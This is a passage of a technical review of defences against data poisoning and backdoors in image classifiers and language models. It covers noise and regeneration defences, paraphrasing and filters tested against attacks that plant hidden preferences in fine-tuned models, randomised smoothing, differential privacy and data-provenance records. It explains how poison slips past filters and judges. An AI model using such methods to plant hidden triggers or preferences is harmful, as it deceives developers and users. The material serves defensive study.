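The team did test this approach, by adding random noise to the copies of each picture that Sleeper Agent uses when it prepares its poison. Attack success against the defended model rose from 21.5% to 31.1%, or to 30.5% when the attacker also added friendly noise from earlier runs. The team concludes that adaptive attacks cannot succeed, because the results lie within one another's margins of 8 to 9 points. But both adapted attacks still worked almost a third of the time, and the overlap is better read as a sign that the test was too small to show whether adapting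 helps.

Training with the complete defence took 37 minutes on one GPU, compared with 48 minutes for EPIC and four and a half hours for the strongest form of an earlier defence that trains on deliberately poisoned pictures. A developer can also compute the friendly noise with a small model and use it to train a larger one. Noise from two smaller models protected the main one equally well and lowered its accuracy by at most 0.3 points. These results do not prove that the defence works. A proof requires random noise under stricter rules, which the next section covers.

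### Regenerating pictures with a generative model

Bhat and colleagues replace each training picture with a close copy made by a generative model, then train the classifier as usual. They built two versions. The first uses an energy-based model, which gives each picture x a score G(x), its energy, that is low for pictures resembling natural ones. Poisoned pictures tend to have higher energy, so the software lowers it in small steps:

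new x = x − s · ∇G(x) + √(2s) · random noise

Here s is the step size and ∇G(x) gives the direction in which the energy rises fastest. Each step makes the picture slightly more natural and adds a little randomness. For models trained from scratch, the paper recommends 150 steps. At around that point, the processed picture is closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version. With too many steps, it drifts away from both.

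The second version uses a diffusion model. The software adds enough noise to a picture to obscure the poison, and the model then removes the noise. An ordinary diffusion model learns to undo 1,000 steps of added noise, so it can generate pictures from pure noise. Bhat and colleagues trained theirs on only the first 250 steps, which made it better at restoring pictures but bad at generating new ones.

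They measured the difference with Narcissus, the clean-label backdoor from the watermark experiments, poisoning 1% of the training pictures:

| Steps the diffusion model trained on | Steps used to clean each picture | Average attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 75 | 7.1% | 91.0% |
| 250 | 150 | 4.2% | 89.6% |
| 1,000 | 75 | 9.1% | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 5.1% | 86.8% |

In the team's main CIFAR-10 tests without a defence, Narcissus succeeded 44% of the time on average, and accuracy was 94.9%. Those tests may have used a different attack strength, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that cleaning lowers accuracy by around four or five points. Success rates also varied widely between targets, reaching 93.6% without a defence for the most vulnerable of the ten classes.

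The developer needs a generative model that has not learned to reproduce the poison. Bhat and colleagues report that their method still worked when the generative model's training data contained poison samples or came from a noticeably different set of images. They report that it also worked against poison made by attackers who knew about the defence.

They also compressed the training pictures as JPEG files, as websites routinely do, and found that this often protected the model better than EPIC or friendly noise. Recompression makes a strict hash check discard many harmless pictures, but it may also remove some of the poison. Future tests should include this simple baseline, because a defence that needs its own generative model should clearly outperform JPEG compression.

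More recent work has mostly made regeneration faster. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes a model that rebuilds each picture from a fixed set of learned visual elements, called a codebook. Faint poison has no matching element, so rebuilding the picture tends to remove it. In tests of three attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was between 0% and 1.64%, and clean accuracy was 91% to 95%. The model cleans a picture in a single pass, which the paper reports is 50 times as fast as diffusion. These are the best figures of any method in this section, but they come from small pictures and known attacks. An attacker who has a copy of the codebook would be a harder test.

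*ECLIPSE* reports that its defence withstood an adaptive attack designed by the same researchers. Others may find a better attack, and Borgnia and colleagues' four-way mixup shows how much that can matter. *ECLIPSE* also relaxes the requirement for clean data, because the developer needs only a very small number of clean pictures to train the diffusion model.

All these methods target faint changes. Liu and colleagues argue that filters or people can easily spot larger ones, which is true of a black square but not of a trigger that looks natural, such as a pair of sunglasses on a face. Noise would leave the sunglasses recognisable, and a generative model would be unlikely to remove them because they appear in many ordinary photographs.

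### Filters that knew what to look for

Paraphrasing is the closest equivalent for text. A language model rewords every training example, which should destroy any poison that depends on exact wording. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrasing and ten other defences in *Phantom Transfer*. Their attack uses short, ordinary-looking answers to give a fine-tuned model a hidden fondness for a chosen subject, which the answers do not openly mention.

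The subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The team fine-tuned four models on the poisoned answers and asked each about 50 questions, such as which religion or country was its favourite. The attack success rate, which is the share of replies that named the chosen subject, averaged 0.25% after fine-tuning on clean answers.

The team first tried to filter out the poisoned data. One filter looked for words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset. Another asked GPT-5.1-mini, a commercial language model, to judge each example. Both filters had a basic version and an "oracle" version that used information no real developer would have. The oracle word filter compared the poisoned data with a clean version of the same dataset, and the oracle judge received a full description of the attack and its subject.

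| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Language-model judge, basic | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Language-model judge, oracle | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

The figures are the share of poison samples that each filter flagged, and all are below 6%. On a clean dataset, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of samples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, so the basic judge was less likely to flag poisoned data than clean data.

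The same kinds of filter had looked excellent on other attacks. Both basic versions caught every example containing a conspicuous trigger word. The oracle judge caught every poison sample in two sets from earlier research on more subtle attacks, while the oracle word filter caught none in one of those sets. When the oracle judge used GPT-5 and was given a description of the code in use, it also found every example in two reconstructed attacks that hid messages in harmless-looking answers, and it flagged no clean examples.

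Removing so few examples made little difference to the trained models. Across the four models and four subjects, the attack succeeded in 47.7% of replies after filtering by the oracle judge, compared with 55.7% when the team removed a random 10% of the data as a control.

Five other filters, tested only on GPT-4.1 mini, did not do much better. Four turned each example into a list of numbers and looked for unusual groups or outliers, and the attack still succeeded in 30% to 82% of replies. The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison for all four subjects. It reduced the attack's success rate to 0% for Stalin, but the rate was still 34% for Catholicism, 36% for the United Kingdom and 56% for Reagan.

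### What paraphrasing achieved

The table shows the attack success rate with no defence, with a random 10% of the examples removed, and with every answer paraphrased by GPT-5.1-mini.

| Model | Subject | No defence | Random 10% removed | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 84% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 16% | 33% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 44% | 50% | 44% |
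| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 66% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 76% | 78% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 65% | 59% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 46% | 36% | 52% |
| Gemma-3 | Catholicism | 62% | 58% | 46% |
| Gemma-3 | Reagan | 92% | 98% | 70% |
| Gemma-3 | Stalin | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemma-3 | United Kingdom | 34% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 | Catholicism | 42% | 64% | 40% |
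| OLMo-2 | Reagan | 74% | 72% | 46% |
| OLMo-2 | Stalin | 2% | 35% | 27% |
| OLMo-2 | United Kingdom | 10% | 32% | 22% |

The reductions from paraphrasing were larger than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call them marginal. Compared with random removal, paraphrasing cut the success rate by more than half in five of the 16 cases and lowered the average from 55.7% to 35.9%. Success rose in only one case, the United Kingdom on GPT-4.1 mini. Still, a model that names the attacker's chosen subject in more than a third of its replies is not safe, so the team's main conclusion holds.

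Individual rows are weak evidence because each figure comes from one training run, and runs evidently differ a lot. Removing a random tenth of the data should not strengthen an attack, yet the success rate for Stalin on OLMo-2 went from 2% to 35%. Compared with no defence, paraphrasing appears to have raised the success rate in three cases instead of one.

The scoring adds more noise. The team also used a looser count that accepted related answers, such as George Bush for Reagan. This count could never be lower than the strict one on the same replies, but for Reagan on GPT-4.1 after paraphrasing, the looser count was 44% and the strict one 60%, so the two must come from separate sets of replies. The averages over all 16 cases are much more reliable than any single comparison.

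Paraphrasing worked worst for the United Kingdom, where the average fell only from 41.5% to 37%, while for Reagan it fell from 82% to 50%. If obviously British words carried the poison, paraphrasing should have worked especially well for the United Kingdom, because it can remove them. In one answer about party supplies, for example, GPT-5.1-mini changed "Bin liners" to "Trash bags". Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations between subjects and subtle patterns of wording and framing. Some of these patterns could survive a change of words, but the team has not identified them.

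The answers were also very short, which left little to rewrite. For example, the paraphrase of "Charlotte Bronte." was "By Charlotte Bronte." The rewriting model could change more in longer answers, but an attacker would also have more room to hide something in them.

A good paraphrase preserves the meaning of the text, including any poison in that meaning. If a planted comment claims that Citroen makes better cars than Renault, as in Graf and colleagues' experiment, a faithful paraphrase will keep that claim. Paraphrasing should be more useful against a backdoor that needs an exact string of characters, provided the string is in the part being rewritten. Draganov and colleagues rewrote only the answers, which would leave a trigger in the prompt, its usual location, unchanged.

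### How much of the data was poisoned

In nearly all these tests, every example in the fine-tuning set was poisoned. That could happen if a developer bought a whole dataset from a dishonest supplier, but it is very different from someone planting comments on the web. The team also tested a backdoor with half of 50,000 examples poisoned, and reports that the backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing.

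This attack depends on the percentage of poison samples rather than their number, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. In tests on Gemma-3 with Catholicism as the subject, 2,000 poison samples among 5,000 examples had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000.

A developer could therefore weaken the attack by adding clean data. If 10% of a dataset is poisoned, a filter that removes 5.8% of the poisoned examples and no clean ones leaves about 9.5% of the dataset poisoned. Doubling the dataset with clean examples reduces the poisoned share to 5%. Draganov and colleagues point out that the developer needs enough trusted data to do this, a requirement most defences are designed to avoid. Dilution also does not weaken every attack, since *Homeopathic Learning* found a backdoor that grew stronger when clean examples diluted the poison.

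## Random noise that gives a guarantee

Unlike the noise defences in the previous section, randomised smoothing and differential privacy can give guarantees. Randomised smoothing trains models on many noisy copies of the training data and takes a vote among them. Differential privacy adds noise to the training steps rather than to the data.

### Hiding the attacker's changes

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled e-mails, and an attacker has changed five of the labels. Before training, the developer flips each label with 10% probability, which changes about 100 of them. Someone who saw only the noisy data would find it hard to tell whether the attacker had changed anything. Models trained on noisy copies of the poisoned data must therefore behave, on average, much like models trained on noisy copies of the clean data.

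In randomised smoothing, the developer makes many such copies, trains a model on each, and takes the most frequent prediction. If the winning class has a large enough lead, the attacker's five changes cannot have decided the vote. The voting defences described earlier limit how many models the poison reaches, whereas randomised smoothing lets it reach every model and uses noise to limit its effect.

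The guarantee covers only changes of the same kind as the noise. Randomly flipping labels protects against a limited number of changed labels, and adding noise to images protects against pixel changes of a limited size.

### Flipping labels at random

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the guarantee for labels. With two classes, a prediction stays the same for up to r changed labels if

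r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) ÷ (2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q)))

Here q is the probability of flipping each label, and p is the winning class's share of the vote over all possible noisy copies. With q = 10%, even a 99% share gives only r ≈ 0.9, less than one changed label. To cover ten changed labels, the other class must win on fewer than one noisy copy in 7 quadrillion. A slower calculation in the same paper covers about twice as many labels for the same share. Even so, no developer could train enough models to confirm shares this high by counting votes.

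Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the counting by using a very simple classifier. An existing neural network turns each picture into a list of features, and a linear model fitted by least squares classifies the features. The score of a new picture is then a weighted sum of the training labels, each of which is 0 or 1:

score = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

The prediction is class 1 if the score is at least ½. The weights α depend on the pictures, not the labels, so the software can calculate them once. It then uses the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, to limit the probability that random flips would push the score across ½. It trains no extra models, and the guarantee is not subject to random error.

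The published guarantees are slightly less strict than they look. The least-squares fit includes a constant that keeps the model's weights small. The calculation treats this constant as fixed, but the team set it partly from the training labels, so an attacker who changed labels would also shift it. The effect is probably small.

The team tested the method on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish. Without a defence, an attacker who could change a different set of training labels for each test picture needed at most 23 changes per picture to alter the model's answer on more than 99% of the test pictures. With smoothing, certified accuracy at 23 changed labels was 81.3%. It stayed above 50% until the attacker could change more than 5% of the labels, or about 90.

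On CIFAR-10, the noise method had a certified accuracy of 50% at 175 changed labels (0.35% of the training set), while Levine and Feizi's voting method for labels had the same accuracy at 392. Voting therefore seems to be the stronger defence on this dataset, although the two methods may have used features of different quality.

A higher q hides more of the attacker's changes but also makes the models worse, which shrinks the winner's lead. More noise therefore does not always give a better guarantee. On Dogfish, the best results came from flipping each label with a probability of 0.01%. At that rate, most noisy copies of the dataset would have no flipped labels, so the guarantee depends on extremely rare copies. Calculating their probability required high-precision arithmetic.

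The features must also come from a source that the attacker cannot poison. For Dogfish, the team used a network trained on ImageNet without its dog and fish images. They suggest that the defence also covers clean-label attacks, because altering a picture until it no longer fits its label is equivalent to changing the label. The theorem does not support this, because it assumes that the pictures are fixed, and altering a picture changes the weights α.

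### Adding noise to the pictures

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, designed a version for backdoors. The developer makes N copies of the training set, adds fresh random noise to every picture in each copy, and trains a model on each. The prediction does not depend on the attacker's trigger patterns if

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here δᵢ is the pattern the attacker added to picture i, and ‖δᵢ‖ is its size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. The strength of the noise is σ. The winner's share of the vote is at least p_A, and the runner-up's is at most p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance along the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 99.3% becomes about 2.46.

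The left side grows with the size of the patterns and the number of poisoned pictures. If the attacker adds the same pattern to four times as many pictures, the guarantee covers a pattern only half as large.

The formula does not cover changes to labels. A typical backdoor attack adds a trigger to some pictures and changes their labels. Weber and colleagues prove that the triggers have no effect, but only compared with a dataset that has the same wrong labels and no triggers. They acknowledge that the model may still be vulnerable to label flipping.

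They also found that models trained on noisy pictures do badly on clean ones, so they add noise to each test picture too. They use a hash of the trained model as the random seed so that each model always adds the same noise. On ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy from around 20% to around 80% for very small patterns.

The main tests used patterns of size 0.1. The table shows the results for a trigger of one pixel. The last three columns count only triggered pictures on which the attack had fooled an ordinary model, so an ordinary model would score 0%. The filters are three existing methods that remove suspicious training examples.

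| Dataset | Models | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, no defence | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, smoothing | Accuracy under attack, best filter | Accuracy under attack, smoothing | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 31.4% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 93.0% | 91.6% | 47.8% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

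Smoothing barely reduced ordinary accuracy, but it left most of the attacked pictures without a guarantee. The tests were also small. The team fine-tuned pretrained models on 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training data, or about 50 pictures for CIFAR-10.

The number of models limits the guarantee. If all 1,000 models agree, the developer can be 99.9% confident that the winner's true share is at least 99.3%. With the noise used for CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.2), the right side of the formula is 0.2 × 2.46 ≈ 0.49, so the guarantee covers a pattern of size 0.1 in at most 24 pictures. With 200 models, the number used for ImageNette, it covers at most 13.

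Many faint attacks are too large for this guarantee. Gradient Matching can change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. If the colour values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 of them by that much gives a total size of about 1.7, which the guarantee would not cover even in a single picture. Another early study, *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), concluded that added noise can give such guarantees in theory but that existing methods had limited effectiveness.

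Smoothing takes much less computation for nearest-neighbour classifiers, because Weber and colleagues found a way to calculate the exact vote shares without training many models. On a set of 4,601 e-mails, certified accuracy (counted as in the table) was between 33% and 42% for the three triggers tested. On CIFAR-10 pictures, where nearest-neighbour classifiers do badly anyway, it was below 2%.

### What differential privacy promises

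Differential privacy was developed to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training, so the finished model cannot reveal much about that record. This also limits the effect of a record that an attacker planted.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, studied this use. Training is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

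P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The probabilities come from the random noise in training. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stricter limit, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. For poisoning, S can be the set of all models that do what the attacker wants, while D is the poisoned dataset and D′ is the clean one.

Unlike a certified radius, differential privacy limits only the probability that training produces a bad model, so an unlucky developer could still get one.

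### Clipping and noise during training

The usual method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes how the developer uses each example's gradient to update the model:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. Calculate the gradient g of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length ‖g‖ is greater than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
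4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise with a standard deviation of z · C to each number in the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the model's parameters.

Ordinary training omits steps 3 and 4. Clipping stops any poison sample from moving the sum by more than C, and the noise hides a movement of that size. The developer calculates ε and δ from the noise multiplier z, the batch size and the number of updates. The stored data do not change, so they still match their hashes.

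### The limit for several poison samples

To extend the guarantee to k poison samples, start with the clean dataset and change one example at a time. Let P₀ be the probability of the attacker's outcome on clean data and P₁, P₂ and so on the probabilities after each change. The definition gives

P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₀ + δ

P₂ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · P₀ + δ(1 + e^ε)

and, after k changes,

P_k ≤ e^(kε) · P₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

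The limit grows exponentially with the number of poison samples. The table shows the highest possible probability of an outcome that has a 1% chance on clean data, leaving out the small δ term.

| Poison samples | ε = 2 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 3 | No limit | 1.3% |
| 10 | No limit | 2.7% |
| 40 | No limit | 55% |
| 47 | No limit | No limit |

For three poison samples and ε = 2, the formula gives a limit of 403%, which guarantees nothing because it is above 100%. Rarer outcomes get somewhat more protection. If the attacker's outcome has a one-in-a-million chance on clean data, the limit is 16% for six poison samples and exceeds 100% for seven.

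ε would have to be below about 0.016 to keep a 1% chance from rising to 50% with 250 poison samples, the number that Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor. Researchers are still working on getting backdoor guarantees from differential privacy, for example in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026).

### Attacks on private models

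Ma and colleagues express the same limit as a minimum amount of work for the attacker. Suppose a score measures how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. When δ is zero, reducing that score by a factor of τ takes at least

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

poison samples. With ε = 0.1, for example, a tenfold reduction takes at least 24.

The researchers attacked two kinds of private training for simple linear models to see how close real attacks come to this limit. One adds noise to the function that training minimises, and the other adds noise to the finished model. The attacker knew the whole training set and the training method, but not the particular noise the developer would draw. The attacker chose which examples to alter, then adjusted them step by step to bring the average result closer to the goal.

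In a test with 317 artificial data points and ε = 0.1, altering ten points had little effect, but the attacks became stronger as the number of altered points rose from 20 to 100. In a test on the medical records of 310 patients, again with ε = 0.1, the attacker could alter up to 100 records and tried to make the model classify ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. The team judged this attack successful against both kinds of training. Altering 100 of 1,598 wine records substantially raised the predicted quality of one of the worst wines.

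In every test, the attacks achieved less than the theory allows. For the wine records, ε was 1, so the limit for 100 altered records was a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to matter in practice. Ma and colleagues suggest that the proven limit may be looser than necessary because the proof does not account for how the particular model learns, or that better attacks may exist. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

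### Protection where the proof is empty

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested DP-SGD and a close variant at settings too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. They found that gradients from poison samples tend to be longer than those from clean samples and point in different directions, and they expected clipping and noise to reduce both differences.

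Their first targeted attack used one clean-label poison sample to make a model misclassify a chosen test example. The attacker could try up to 100 samples for each target, and the attack counted as successful if any of them worked. In the table, the accuracy loss is a share of the model's original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 40% is a 50% loss.

| Dataset | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy loss |
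|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | None | 46.6% | None |
| Purchase-100 | Clipping | 9.3% | Under 10% |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) | Clipping | 1.3% | 4% |
| FashionMNIST | Clipping and noise | 0% | Under 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 50.0% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Clipping | 21.0% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clipping and noise | 21.2% | 15% |

Clipping without noise gives no differential privacy, yet it provided most of the protection against poisoning. In one example from Purchase-100, the poison gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as the clean ones during ordinary training and 1.1 times as long with DP-SGD. Adding noise should not normally recover as much accuracy as it did on CIFAR-10, so those results need repeating.

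An attacker with several poison samples did much better. On Purchase-100, with a simple linear model, the attack still succeeded in more than 94% of cases at every clipping limit, although the average number of samples it needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. Clipping limits each gradient separately, so several poison samples in the same batch can still add up to a large update to the model. Strong noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy.

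The defence also gave mixed results against attacks on overall accuracy. The team trained a model to tell dresses from coats and added randomly mislabelled pictures equal to 40% of the clean data. Clipping reduced the accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack with the same amount of poison, and the tightest limit reported increased the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%.

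Hong and colleagues call the stronger attack unrealistic because its 4,320 poison samples were copies of only three pictures. But Koh and colleagues' work on filters suggests that removing exact copies would not reliably stop such an attack, so the failure shows a real weakness in clipping.

### A private language model

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy. The model was then the largest openly available one of this kind. Its guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to any single sequence of 1,024 tokens.

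The guarantee is stated in terms of changed sequences rather than documents. The training software cuts long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together. It can also include a document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts separately. One poisoned web page could therefore use up several changes. The guarantee applies after packing, so if an added document shifts the points where the software cuts later documents, their altered sequences count as changes too.

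This guarantee is far too weak to cover the attack that Souly and colleagues tested, whose 250 poisoned documents would fill about 410 sequences. With VaultGemma's values, the δ term alone exceeds 100% at 13 or more changed sequences, so the guarantee no longer rules out any outcome, even one that would be impossible on clean data. The actual protection could extend further, as it did in the smaller models that Hong and colleagues tested, but Google reports no poisoning test.

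Private training needs huge batches because the amount of noise in each update does not depend on the batch size, so a larger batch makes the noise smaller relative to the useful signal. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 updates on batches of about 518,000 sequences. It processed roughly 53 trillion tokens in total, or about four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion tokens.

The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

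| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training produces models about as capable as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training method.

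*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) later found a similar loss in longer answers. On science topics, VaultGemma's average score for factual accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2.

The especially large drop on TriviaQA may come from the same limit on each example's influence that hinders poisoning. Many facts appear in only a few documents, and DP-SGD cannot distinguish a rare fact from a planted claim. A developer who reduces ε to protect against more poison samples can therefore expect the model to learn fewer rare facts.

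Using differential privacy only in fine-tuning takes much less computation, but it does not remove anything the model learned in pretraining. Google makes this point about private information, and it also applies to a backdoor planted in the pretraining data.

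## Applying the defences to web-scale training

Even a developer with the resources for any of these defences would have trouble applying them to a web corpus. Most web pages have no one to sign them. The defences for fine-tuning require a clean pretrained model, which usually comes from another company.

### Pages with no signer and no original

A general web crawl has no trusted earlier version to check hashes against, and nobody reviews the edits. The NSA guidance adds that the size of a change doesn't indicate poisoning either, because honest sites often replace a whole page between crawls.

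A crawler can verify which domain a page came from, because an encrypted connection authenticates the domain. But this doesn't identify who wrote the text. It also leaves no signature that others could check later, so anyone who uses the crawl has to trust the crawler's log.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, reviewed the tools for tracing training data and concluded that no complete system exists. Tools such as content credentials apply to single pictures, recordings or files, but training sets are compilations. Some combine hundreds of earlier datasets, and the record of where each part came from is often lost. The table shows the paper's comparison of three large collections of data or records.

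| Collection | Coverage | What it records | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Much of the web | Address, time of download and the page itself | High |
| Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets | Very large | Varies from one dataset to the next | Often incorrect |
| Data Provenance Initiative | Popular text datasets | Sources, licences and creators | High, because experts check it by hand |

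Longpre and colleagues focused mainly on copyright, consent and privacy, where most errors are honest mistakes. Poisoning makes the weaknesses more serious. Users write most of Hugging Face's dataset descriptions, so an attacker who uploads a dataset can also lie about where it came from. Common Crawl's records are harder to falsify, but a page's address and date are of little use in identifying who wrote a comment on it.

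Companies also have reasons to keep their records private. Longpre and colleagues note that publishing a dataset's contents makes a lawsuit more likely, and they suggest legal protection for companies that disclose. Cesarano and Monperrus add that some licences forbid disclosure and that training methods may be trade secrets. They propose signed statements that reveal only one fact about a model's history. For example, a company could confirm that it had not used a particular withdrawn dataset without listing the ones it did use. A developer can still keep good records for its own use, but keeping them secret harms everyone who builds on its model.

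### Data that keeps changing

A dataset can change even if the developer's code does not. A supplier may alter its cleaning procedure, or a crawling service may change how it removes duplicates. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that such changes enter the training set unnoticed unless the developer records the state of each source at the time of collection. Dataset versioning software can help by freezing a copy that later training runs refer to.

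Every cleaning step, such as extracting the text from a page, changes the data so that it no longer matches the previous hash. The NSA guidance recommends storing each lasting change as a new entry, with a description of the change and the signature of whoever made it.

Storing five hashes for each of a billion documents would take 160 gigabytes, compared with about 5 terabytes for the text itself at 5 kilobytes per document. Showing that each step did only what it should is harder. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that an independent party repeat the steps that always give the same output and compare hashes. Only training itself would then rely on weaker evidence.

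Repeating a step exactly requires the same version of every program involved, and there can be many. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems, which together depended, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 software packages. The total came to about 392 million lines of code. Preparing data would require only some of this software, but any of the software used could alter the data.

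Some steps, such as removing duplicates, also need more than a record for each document. Suppose the same article appears on 40 sites and the software keeps one copy. If the record lists only that copy's site, the developer loses the evidence that 40 sites carried the article. The consensus rule described earlier would need that evidence.

Deletion is also difficult, because an append-only record is meant to keep everything. Longpre and colleagues mention that the *New York Times* had its articles removed from Common Crawl, and the NSA guidance accepts that developers sometimes need to delete old material. With a Merkle tree, the developer can delete a document and keep its hash. The remaining documents still match the signed root, but nobody can inspect the deleted one.

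Good records would matter most after someone discovers an attack. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a comparable case from December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the image dataset LAION-5B. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. A developer who found 250 poisoned documents in a popular corpus would have the same difficulty identifying the models trained on it.

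### Inherited models, synthetic data and purchased labels

Many developers never see the pretraining data. Google (2025) describes a typical process in which one team trains a large model and a separate team fine-tunes it for a particular task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concludes that no single organisation can practically vet all the outside data and models it uses. It also says that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem, so developers cannot reliably clean a suspect model.

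A signature on a model gives limited protection because people often run a different file from the one its maker signed. To fit a large model on an ordinary computer, someone, usually a third party, quantises it by storing its parameters with fewer bits. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face and found that none included enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

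The zero result is partly due to the test, because the file format has no place to record the software environment used for the conversion. The inputs were available for 148 of the 198. In a trial with four collections, Liu and Tsai supplied two settings that the descriptions had left out and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem.

But an exact match would show only that the conversion was honest. An honest conversion may carry over a backdoor from the original model. Liu and Tsai also exclude attacks in which someone designs the original parameters to misbehave after honest quantisation.

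Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, extends the problem to the dataset. The new model then depends on the model that wrote the examples and on that model's prompts and training data. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that existing formats for signed software records assume each product has a single parent, and cannot represent this history. Reading the examples may not reveal the poisoning either, since Draganov and colleagues planted a preference through answers that looked ordinary.

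Purchased labels can hide the same dependence. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that some crowd workers secretly use language models for annotation. A developer who pays three companies for human judgements may therefore receive labels that all came from the same undisclosed model. A signature from each company would show who delivered the labels but not how the workers produced them.

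### What official bodies ask for

The NSA and its partners, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, published the most detailed official advice on these problems in May 2025. It is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that use AI in their daily operations. Its main recommendations on poisoning are:

- Sign the original data and every revision, using signatures that can withstand quantum computers.
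- Keep the data in a signed, append-only database, check its certificate before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails.
- Have curators certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it.
- Require the makers of outside datasets and models to certify that they contain no known compromised data.
- Combine several distinct models so that poison may affect only some of them.

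The certificates would let a buyer hold the supplier responsible. They would offer little protection against an attack that nobody has noticed, because a supplier can honestly certify that it knows of no poison.

The advice on combining models omits the fact that voting works only if the developer limits how many models each example can reach. The guarantees described earlier require this limit because models trained on the same poisoned corpus may all learn the same backdoor.

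The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples when there are few of them. Later results from Souly and colleagues make it doubtful that this works for large corpora, although it may still weaken attacks that depend on the percentage of poisoned data.

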